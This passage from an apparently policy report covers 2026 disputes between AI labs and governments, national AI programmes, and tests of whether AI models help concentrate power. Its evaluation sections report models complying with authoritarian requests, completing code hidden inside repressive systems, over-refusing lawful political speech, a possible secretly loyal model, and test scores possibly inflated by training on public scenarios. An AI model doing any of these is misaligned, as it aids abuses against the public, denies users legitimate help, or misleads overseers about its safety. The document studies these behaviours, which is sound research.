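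On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

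The Pentagon moved away from Claude without waiting for the courts, but it kept using the model for a while, mostly through software from the contractor Palantir. The Washington Examiner cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped the US strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon no longer had to accept them. The government's power as a customer mattered more within the military than either ruling, though Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from a much wider boycott elsewhere.

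### Who could use Mythos

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. A model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so there was a good argument for giving defenders access first, but Anthropic decided who counted as a defender.

The company needed no special legal authority to choose who got access, because companies can generally choose their customers. A hospital or small software firm that it left out had no right to demand access and nobody to appeal to. If a government agency had decided which organisations got help protecting their networks first, those left out could at least have complained to their representatives in Congress.

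The government had some influence because Anthropic wanted good relations with it. The company briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company had access, and later extended access to government partners. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model. Lin cited news reports from about the same time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was an intolerable security risk.

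The talks also show why a lab with an unusually capable model is hard to punish. The Pentagon could replace Claude for most purposes because other companies sold something similar. But if Mythos could find flaws that no other model could, an agency that refused to use it would have left its own networks exposed. Choices like this could lead people to depend on one company's AI for protection, as Cotra fears, although in April the government still had other ways to defend itself.

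### Licences for foreign users

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were then withdrawn worldwide, and the department lifted the requirement on 30 June.

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the US as an export to that person's country. A company that sells to millions of people over the internet doesn't usually know their nationality, so if the same principle applied to using a model, the only quick way to be sure of complying would be to block all users, including Americans.

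The Commerce Department's power to require export licences comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can use it quickly. In 2022, it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell certain chips to China. The act also exempts these decisions from the law under which courts normally strike down arbitrary decisions by government agencies. That law was one of the grounds on which Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California. A company could still argue that an export rule violated the Constitution, but its case would be narrower, and foreign customers who lost access would have an even weaker one.

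The case for controls of this kind is serious. The US denies advanced chips to China partly to keep it from having the most capable AI, and this achieves less if Chinese users can rent the best American model. A cyber-capable model could also help foreign attackers. But a lab that loses foreign customers has less money for its next model. Some of those customers would turn to open-weight models that are a few months behind, and allies would learn that Washington could cut them off.

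The requirement ended within the month. Anthropic had to wait six months for a final ruling on the Pentagon's measures, so even a successful lawsuit against the requirement would probably have been decided too late to matter. When a control works this fast, officials effectively make the final decision, and a company's best hope is to change their minds.

### Should the government own shares?

Trump, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI have all suggested that the government hold shares in AI companies. People with such different politics can agree on this because shares can serve different purposes. They can give the public a portion of the profits, votes on how a company is run, or a veto over certain decisions.

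Two deals from 2025 show how much government ownership of a company can differ from government control over it. The government took about 10% of Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, but received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government obtained a "golden share" that let the president block plant closures and other decisions. This gave the government far more control than its Intel stake did, but no claim to a large part of the profits.

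A proposal by itself gives the government no power over a lab. To get shares, the government needs the company to agree to issue them, the owners to sell, or Congress to pass a law. If it just took the shares, the owners could sue for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The outcome would depend partly on how badly a lab wanted something in return, such as contracts, electricity or an export licence. After a year in which the government had threatened one lab's business over a contract term, it would be hard to tell whether the next lab had agreed freely.

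Public ownership might spread the gains from AI if people lose their jobs to it. But Drago's argument about the resource curse is a reason to be careful, because a government that relied on dividends from AI labs would need its taxpayers less. It would also have a conflict of interest. Suppose it owned 10% of two labs, and a merger would raise their combined value by $100 billion because customers would have nowhere else to go. The government would gain $10 billion by allowing a merger that its antitrust officials ought to block.

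### The September accord and a request to slow down together

The White House accord of 29 September came four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Because an accord is voluntary, it is quicker to reach than a law and easier to leave. Unless its terms are also in a contract or a statute, nobody can normally enforce it in court, and the next president can ignore it. People outside the negotiations, including smaller labs and the public, have little opportunity to contest its terms.

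The labs have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate their pace, but the White House can't grant one by agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to delay their products may do so. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify restraining competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

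The Justice Department could promise not to sue the labs, but state governments and private customers could still sue, and customers who won could collect three times their losses. A full exemption from antitrust law would take an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had considered using against Anthropic, offers a narrower route. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could cooperate during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

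The labs have a reasonable argument for an exemption. If one of them delays its next model for six more months of safety work, it may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't stop. All of them might prefer to wait, as the countries in *The Manhattan Trap* might, but not alone. An exemption would remove the legal obstacle to a joint pause.

A pause by American labs wouldn't remove their Chinese competitors, whose models have recently been about seven months behind on average. If American labs stopped for six months and Chinese labs kept up their pace, about one month of the lead would remain. Anyone who thinks the lead is vital will find that alarming, while someone more worried about losing control of AI may find it acceptable.

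An exemption could also help the leading labs and harm everyone else. Companies allowed to discuss release dates can learn each other's plans, and might delay a cheaper product as well as a dangerous one. They could also agree on safety rules that only the largest labs can afford to follow. Congress could reduce these risks by limiting the exemption to specific safety measures, keeping prices and customers out of the discussions, and setting an end date. Even with these limits, labs that plan their work together will be less independent, and independent labs that can check one another's models are one of the main safeguards against a company seizing power.

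### How far these cases apply to stronger systems

The Pentagon replaced Claude in well under a year. If one lab's model were far better than the rest, the government couldn't easily switch suppliers, and it would have a much stronger reason to compel the lab to cooperate. Hegseth considered compulsion even when he had alternatives. The company would also have more power to refuse, so neither side's behaviour in 2026 is a good guide to what it would do in that situation.

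A lab's power to restrain the government would also depend on how it delivers its models. Anthropic couldn't shut down the copies of Claude that the military was using. A lab that ran a future system in its own data centres could shut it down, which would make the government's fear of a private veto much more realistic. If the government held the weights and enough compute, the lab's contract would barely restrain officials, since nobody outside the government would know when they broke it. A refusal that the lab had trained into the model might last longer, at least until someone retrained it.

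Courts may also be too slow. In California they took six months to reach a final ruling, while METR's measure of AI capability had recently been doubling about every four months. During an intelligence explosion, a ruling that took six months might apply to a system that was already obsolete.

Federal agencies acted quickly on Trump's post, which is some evidence of how officials respond to a president's orders. That same Friday, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform used across the government, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Others, including the Treasury and the nuclear safety regulator, followed within days, although none of these agencies had been part of the Pentagon's dispute. Lin later found the order unlawful. But dropping a software supplier is routine, and officials who did so without protest might still refuse to help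 cancel an election.

Nobody in these disputes was trying to seize power, and the disputes happened in public. There is a court record because Anthropic had the money to sue and was willing to argue with the government openly. If another lab had quietly accepted every government demand, or a president had quietly accepted a lab's demands, there might be no record.

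## National AI programmes outside the United States

Most countries have no frontier AI lab, so their ministries and companies rely on models that American or Chinese firms train. Many of their governments now fund a domestic alternative. South Korea's attempt is the easiest to follow because its government held a public contest and eliminated teams in rounds.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to find the country's best foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the ministry wanted a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. TechCrunch put the government's original pledge at about 530 billion won ($390 million). Much of the support was access to GPUs, the chips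 used to train AI models. Five teams entered, and the ministry planned to cut them to two.

The first round, in January 2026, removed NC AI and Naver Cloud, whose parent company runs South Korea's biggest search engine. The ministry decided that Naver's model wasn't independent enough because it contained an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry then changed its rules to let in another team, the start-up Motif Technologies.

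Four teams took part in the second round in August. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) lists the scores the ministry released.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average | Gap between best and worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, even though Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. The ministry itself said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the US and China.

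The scoring formula is part of the reason. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, and Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four, which is consistent with dividing each score by four. By the same calculation, its lead over Upstage would have shrunk to 2.5. A team could fall up to 7.4 points behind a competitor on the expert and user scores, so a clear lead on the index wasn't enough.

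Motif asked for the detailed scores and asked whether users could see whose model they were testing, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria and that practical use mattered as much as test results. That is reasonable for a model that factories and public offices are supposed to adopt. But because the ministry kept each team's scores secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether Motif's model was hard to use or whether better-known names had helped its competitors. The ministry also recruited 185 members of the public to try the models. Their votes counted for ten points and didn't change the result, an official said at a briefing covered by Ahn (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*.

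### One large project instead of several small ones

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, soon questioned whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months. Officials said Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April, had shown how far frontier AI had advanced.

In October the South Korean government announced a separate frontier project. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in return for shares, and private investors would also have to contribute. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data. The government might put the money into a new company that included several of the country's top developers.

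The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said companies and experts had told him that South Korea could catch up only by concentrating its resources. Aghion and colleagues found that spreading subsidies worked better, except perhaps where only a very large firm can be efficient. Ryu's position assumes that frontier AI is such an exception. On the study's measure of how widely subsidies are spread, equal support for three teams scores 0.67 and support for a single company scores 0.

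In an interview session published by Ahn (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called catching up with the Americans unrealistic. He said South Korea could aim to come close to China's best open models. Anyone can download those models, so it isn't obvious why a country should spend billions to match them. The best reasons are that Chinese companies might stop publishing their weights, and that a country that has trained its own model has people who can train the next one.

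The original contest continues, with two winners due in February 2027, and now emphasises models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the contest still has a purpose, because Korean users would prefer a successful frontier model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was also meant to reach the frontier, and that next year's frontier will be different again (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

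Lawmakers were more worried about favouritism. Park Jeong-ha, of the opposition, said that 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money could create a monopoly. Bae answered that the ministry had first planned to give the project to the contest's two winners. Each would have gone from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000, which might have looked like a gift, so he chose an open call and a share purchase instead. He also admitted that officials had kept minutes of only some of the project's planning meetings, as Seo (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

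The National Assembly approved the 2027 budget on 2 December. The ministry's September proposal allocated 5.6 trillion won to top models and related technology, and 1.9 trillion to AI services and their use (Seo (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*). If Ding is right that countries gain most from using a technology widely, the larger share should go to services and their use. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants public agencies to be the first customers of Korean AI companies instead of building their own chatbots, so that start-ups can show other buyers a record of sales. He also wants the government to reserve some GPUs for small firms and universities (Kim (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*).

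### What 4.7 trillion won buys

The table compares the state's $3.48 billion share of the frontier project with other costs. The training and data-centre figures are rough estimates from *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis by two University of Surrey researchers.

| Item | Cost | Compared with the Korean project |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for the contest's three teams, second half of 2026 | $0.09 billion | 3% |
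| One frontier training run, late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion | 29% to 86% |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | About $40 billion | 11 times |
| Amazon's planned capital spending, 2026 | About $220 billion | 63 times |

The Korean money would apparently pay for at least one frontier training run, but estimates of a run's cost usually count only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up, and they leave out most of the earlier experiments. South Korea has to buy the chips outright. Amazon will spend as much as the Korean government's contribution in about six days. With the 11 trillion won that Park expected from private investors, the project's funding would equal about 20 days of Amazon's spending.

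The project's budget also looks high, at about $290,000 per GPU, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 in Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Newer chips, networking and buildings may explain some of the difference, or the two figures may count GPUs differently.

South Korea's best hope is that catching up costs much less than leading, as Goldstein and Salib argue. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best, but they don't think it can keep pace with the leaders, because it would have to spend more every year.

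### China's chosen companies

In 2017, China's government assigned a field of AI to each of four favoured companies, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek. Alibaba was given city management and iFlytek was given speech. The government added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018.

DeepSeek and Moonshot weren't on the list because neither existed until 2023. The officials had divided AI into separate applications, but the most important product turned out to be a general-purpose model that could handle many of them.

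Some of the chosen companies did well. Alibaba's Qwen models are among China's best, Baidu runs a large robotaxi service, and Alibaba and Tencent invested in Moonshot. But official favour also made companies easier targets for the US government. In October 2019 it restricted exports to iFlytek and SenseTime, which it accused of helping the Chinese government repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

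The Chinese government took much more interest in DeepSeek once the company had succeeded. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping the next month. Soon afterwards the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the US. Beijing also wanted a successful Chinese chipmaker, and in August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. According to the report, the attempt failed and delayed the model.

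China now spreads its support more widely than it did in 2017. Several city governments, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, have invested in Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. The national government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption and aims for 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The plan is closer to what Ding recommends than South Korea's budget is.

Competition between Chinese labs has produced strong models, but it gives the public little protection from the state. Every lab answers to the same regulators, just as the facial-recognition companies all sold to the same police. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and many need a security assessment before launch.

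### Mistral, Europe and Britain

Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023, and within months the company was influencing the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the Act, partly because they feared these would hold back European companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, argued for lighter rules while advising Mistral and owning shares in it. The final law included duties for general-purpose models, but they were lighter for most open models.

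In February 2024, weeks after EU governments had approved the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a company presented as Europe's alternative to the large American companies had been negotiating with one of them. Mistral had benefited from the national-champion argument without having to promise anything in return, as had happened with Zuckerberg's notes about China.

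Mistral's largest outside backer is now ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for about 11% of the company. Nvidia, American venture capital firms and the French state investment bank, Bpifrance, have also invested. If the Korean ministry's ranking is right, a model from Motif, a start-up that South Korea had just eliminated, scored higher in August 2026 than any from Mistral, Europe's best-funded lab.

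The EU is putting more of its effort into computing power. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five gigafactories. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The EU will also have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

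The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 called for national champions at the frontier. The government's investments since then have been more modest. Its Sovereign AI Unit began investing £500 million in domestic firms in April 2026, and a separate hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. British companies are also training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and plan to release it in late 2026. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts of electricity, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

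Britain has an unusual strength in its AI Security Institute, which can test other countries' models. The tests of Kimi K3 show that a government that can't build a frontier model can still find out for itself what one can do, rather than rely on the developer's word.

### Losing access in June 2026

In June 2026, a US licence requirement led to the worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Some companies had built the models into their daily work, and their tasks stopped halfway through. Customers who had bought access through a large cloud company lost it too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers had no remedy under their contracts. Allies had no exemption at first. Two weeks later, only certain trusted partners received one, which covered the more specialised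 model.

President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The immediate harm was limited because the withdrawal lasted under three weeks and customers could still use other companies' models. Woodward and Rogoyski say the danger to national security lies in the future, since most successful hackers still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software. They worry that defenders will come to need the best models, and that attackers will have something similar whatever the US government decides.

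Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a precedent for national AI programmes. The US kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system because, despite decades of alliance, it could not fully trust American promises of access. But Galileo only had to match a slowly changing service. A European copy of today's best AI model would be out of date by the time it was ready.

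Heavy spending alone does not end a country's dependence on the United States. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, over 40 times South Korea's planned stake in its frontier project. Its AI systems still run on American chips, and it had to accept US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national projects in the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

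### What a middle-sized state can control

Woodward and Rogoyski prefer to ask which parts of AI a state controls, since sovereignty over all of it is beyond nearly everyone.

| Part of AI | What control requires | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic data centres for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and deployment | Laws on who may hold data, and the power to audit systems in use | Modest |
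| Adapting models | Further training of open-weight models for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent evaluators and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training at the frontier | Huge clusters, power stations and experienced researchers | Billions of dollars, rising every year |

They consider the first four realistic for most countries and the last realistic only for the US and China. South Korea's prices suggest they are right about running models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, which would cost about $3.8 million a year at the rent officials quoted for the contest's GPUs. Serving a whole population takes far more, but officials expect about 2,000 GPUs to be enough for a public chatbot with ten million daily users.

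Based on the table, they recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. These organisations should store the model's weights themselves, have enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching over. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, share facilities with their neighbours, train more people and keep up basic cybersecurity.

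One objection is that export controls on AI will fail anyway, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can fail slowly, and a country could suffer for months or years in the meantime. Since the June withdrawal, the US has set up a process for reviewing models before release, and governments tend to reuse a power once they have found that it works, so the withdrawal may not be a one-off.

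One weakness of the plan, which its designers partly admit, is its reliance on China. A second supplier from a different producer country will usually be Chinese, as will many of the best open-weight models, and some governments won't trust these in a power grid or a defence ministry. The US government has considered restricting Chinese open models, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Stored weights would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models each month. South Korea's frontier project makes more sense as insurance against losing access to new models than as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

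### Does a second-tier champion spread power?

A lab that trails the leaders by several months can weaken threats from Washington or Beijing, though it won't let its government dictate to either. A country with a usable model of its own loses less if it is cut off from foreign ones, and if the lab publishes its weights, other countries get the same protection. This spreads power among more countries, but only a little.

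A national AI programme could affect a government's power at home more than its power abroad. A government's power over other countries depends on how its AI compares with theirs, but its power over its own citizens depends mostly on what the AI can do. In Beraja and colleagues' study, Chinese police reduced unrest with software far less advanced than frontier AI. A second-tier model could likewise be good enough for watching a population even if it were useless against a superpower.

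In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police were slow to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to the soldiers' and police officers' reluctance. If one partly state-owned company supplied the AI that ran the security forces, citizens would depend on its engineers having designed the AI to allow similar restraint.

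Nothing in the frontier project involves such a system. For now, South Korea's dependence on foreign models also offers some protection, because a domestic champion can't charge monopoly prices or control what people read while its customers can use Claude, Gemini or Qwen. That protection would shrink if the government required its agencies to buy Korean models, or blocked foreign ones in the name of sovereignty.

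The contest kept several Korean labs going, though none of them is close to the frontier. The new frontier project might get closer and make the country more independent of other countries, but it could leave one dominant lab with the state as a major shareholder. The government could partly offset this concentration of control by making published weights and independent testing conditions of its investment. It can still set those conditions before the project starts in March 2027.

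## Policy exercises, tests of AI models and opinion surveys

In February 2026 Anthropic had three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and in June allied governments lost access to the company's newest models without warning. Decisions this fast leave little time for study, so some institutes run exercises in which officials rehearse them. Researchers also test whether AI models would help someone take power, and pollsters ask the public who should control the technology.

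### Rehearsing a race

In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got stricter rules a year later. Its three lead facilitators ran it from September 2020 to July 2024, and an outside party then questioned them about what they had learned.

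Their lessons are judgements about a game whose rules give everyone a reason to race. They are useful for spotting patterns, but not for estimating how likely a real race, agreement or seizure of a lab would be.

Each "Day After AGI" exercise takes two hours. Players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Girven, writing for the RAND team behind the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders spent a combined total of over 1,400 hours in these sessions, which implies about 13 players per session. The total has since risen to hundreds of runs, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

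*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to the national-champion argument, which had by then been run six times. Players first hear from US intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

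Players disagreed mainly about premise 2. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to skip its normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a company's claim to have AGI was true, and whether being first would matter for long.

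The scenario's designers had China already racing, put all the players on the American side, and had simulated staff supply their options. The company also wanted the government's help, so the exercise couldn't show what officials would do to a lab that refused them, as Anthropic did four months after the report came out. The exercise is better evidence of how people reason about a race than of how often governments would choose one. Still, the readiness to skip procedures is a warning, because a leader can most easily get around the usual checks in an emergency.

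Scenarios also become outdated quickly. In 2025 the designers used a $200 billion Chinese programme to create a crisis in their scenario, but Amazon alone planned to spend more than that in 2026.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a crisis that AI had helped to cause. Senior officials are better stand-ins for a real cabinet than a mixed group of researchers and executives, but three exercises about misuse are weak evidence of whether their governments would join a race.

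### Asking models to help a dictator

A ruler with AI soldiers and officials would have less to fear from human disobedience, but the AI itself could refuse orders. In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested whether five leading models would refuse in *The Dictatorship Eval*, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Some requests came from the state, such as building a mass surveillance system. Others came from a company that wanted to hide safety problems from inspectors or find its critics in its customers' data.

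AI models graded the answers out of five, with no model grading its own, and Hall counted a score of four or five as resistance. He had not yet checked a sample of the grades against human judgement.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts. All the models complied more often when Hall used euphemisms. When he spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, but DeepSeek always complied.

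At the hardest of his six levels, he hid the request in an ordinary programming job. The surrounding code made the request's authoritarian purpose fairly obvious, but all five models did almost all of the jobs. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social-credit database. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people the system had identified as the company's critics. In a rare refusal, Claude declined to improve code for targeting dissidents.

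This last result matters most for the threat of an AI-enabled coup, because a large plot consists mostly of small, routine tasks. A model that refuses to plan a police state but will maintain that state's database would do little to hinder the plotters.

Hall is unsure how often models should refuse. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from an honest public agency or a repressive one, and the model often can't tell which. If labs train models to refuse whenever the models are in doubt, private companies will overrule elected governments, which was the America First Policy Institute's objection to Anthropic's contract terms. Hall thinks that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws and contracts should determine when they refuse.

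Anthropic later adopted the test under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions, according to Hall's newsletter Free Systems. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 gave fewer bad or borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in a new set of long conversations about elections. But Hall's scenarios are public, and he says Anthropic used them to train its models as well as to test them. A higher score could therefore reflect training on those scenarios. He wants more scenarios that researchers keep secret from the labs.

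Even a perfect score would have limited value. Hall points out that a lab's chief executive or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. A model secretly loyal to one person could also refuse every request in a test and still obey that person. And anyone whose request Claude refuses can try DeepSeek, whose weights are free to download. Refusals by the strictest models therefore stop a plot only if it needs abilities that laxer models don't have yet.

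Foreign governments can also benefit from models that comply with harmful requests. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight companies with requests based on over 2,100 real campaigns in which authoritarian states tried to influence opinion abroad. The test used four ways of framing the requests. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the material more harmful than the original.

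### When the ambition sounds lawful

Most of Hall's requests were for things a decent official would refuse to do. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary ambition instead in *PowerBench*. They note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Such rules are hard to apply when a request mentions nothing illegal.

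They sent 576 such requests, and 192 control requests that would not shift anyone's power, to 12 American and 12 Chinese models. In one request, a new academic wants to become the only person who decides the terms of use for a national research archive. Changes to those terms currently need a vote of all registered contributors.

| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
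| Somebody else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| – from one person | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The models refused the control requests, such as writing dark fiction or one-sided arguments, nearly as often as they refused requests to help with power grabs. Some of what looks like resistance to power grabs is therefore general caution. But refusals of power-grab requests tripled when a whole society stood to lose instead of one person, while refusals of control requests showed no such trend. The models differed widely, refusing between 1% and 35% of the requests that would shift power.

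Martorell and colleagues then varied the nationalities. For power grabs, the odds of refusal were 16% lower when the US would lose power than when an American would gain it. Chinese and American models showed the same bias, so a government can't assume that a domestic lab's models will be biased in its favor. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which would give an agent a reason to pose as a human.

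The test used single messages and switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning made refusals less common. Because the requests never mentioned illegal methods, the results don't show how the models would respond to an openly criminal plan.

### Refusals that protect rulers

A model can also help an authoritarian government by refusing to help its opponents. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 96 requests from Hall's test and compared some of them with other harmful requests. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

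Their second experiment used 216 requests for help with peaceful, lawful politics, in matching versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused more often when the city was Beijing or Shanghai than when it was Washington, Atlanta or an invented town. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. This resembles Chinese censorship, which earlier research found targets collective action more than criticism.

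The problem extends beyond Chinese politics. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. Models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority.

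A high refusal rate isn't necessarily good. A model that refused 90% of a dictator's requests and 90% of his opponents' would leave the dictator with an advantage, since he has other people to help him. Testers need to measure how often a model refuses each kind of request.

### Whom Americans want in charge

Americans tend to want the government to check AI companies, but many doubt that it will do the job well. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, found in June that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

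A Fox News poll in late 2025 found almost the same support for government oversight as AIPI's 62%. Asked who should oversee AI, 26% of voters chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president, a total of 61%. The tech industry was the most common single answer, at 28%, only because the poll split the government into three options. The poll also suggests that most voters who want the government to oversee AI don't want the president to do it.

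People can want the government to act on AI without trusting it to do so well. In a 2026 CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026 on people's confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" and in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly". Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government. Some Democrats may have been judging the Republican president rather than the institution. If so, opinion could shift again after an election.

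Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and asked whether they trusted the government or the company more "to determine whether the model is safe". People who trusted neither still had to choose one. The survey also asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal for public ownership of AI companies. The answers don't distinguish people who want a share of the profits from people who want the government to have a veto like the one it has over US Steel.

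### Safety or a lead over China

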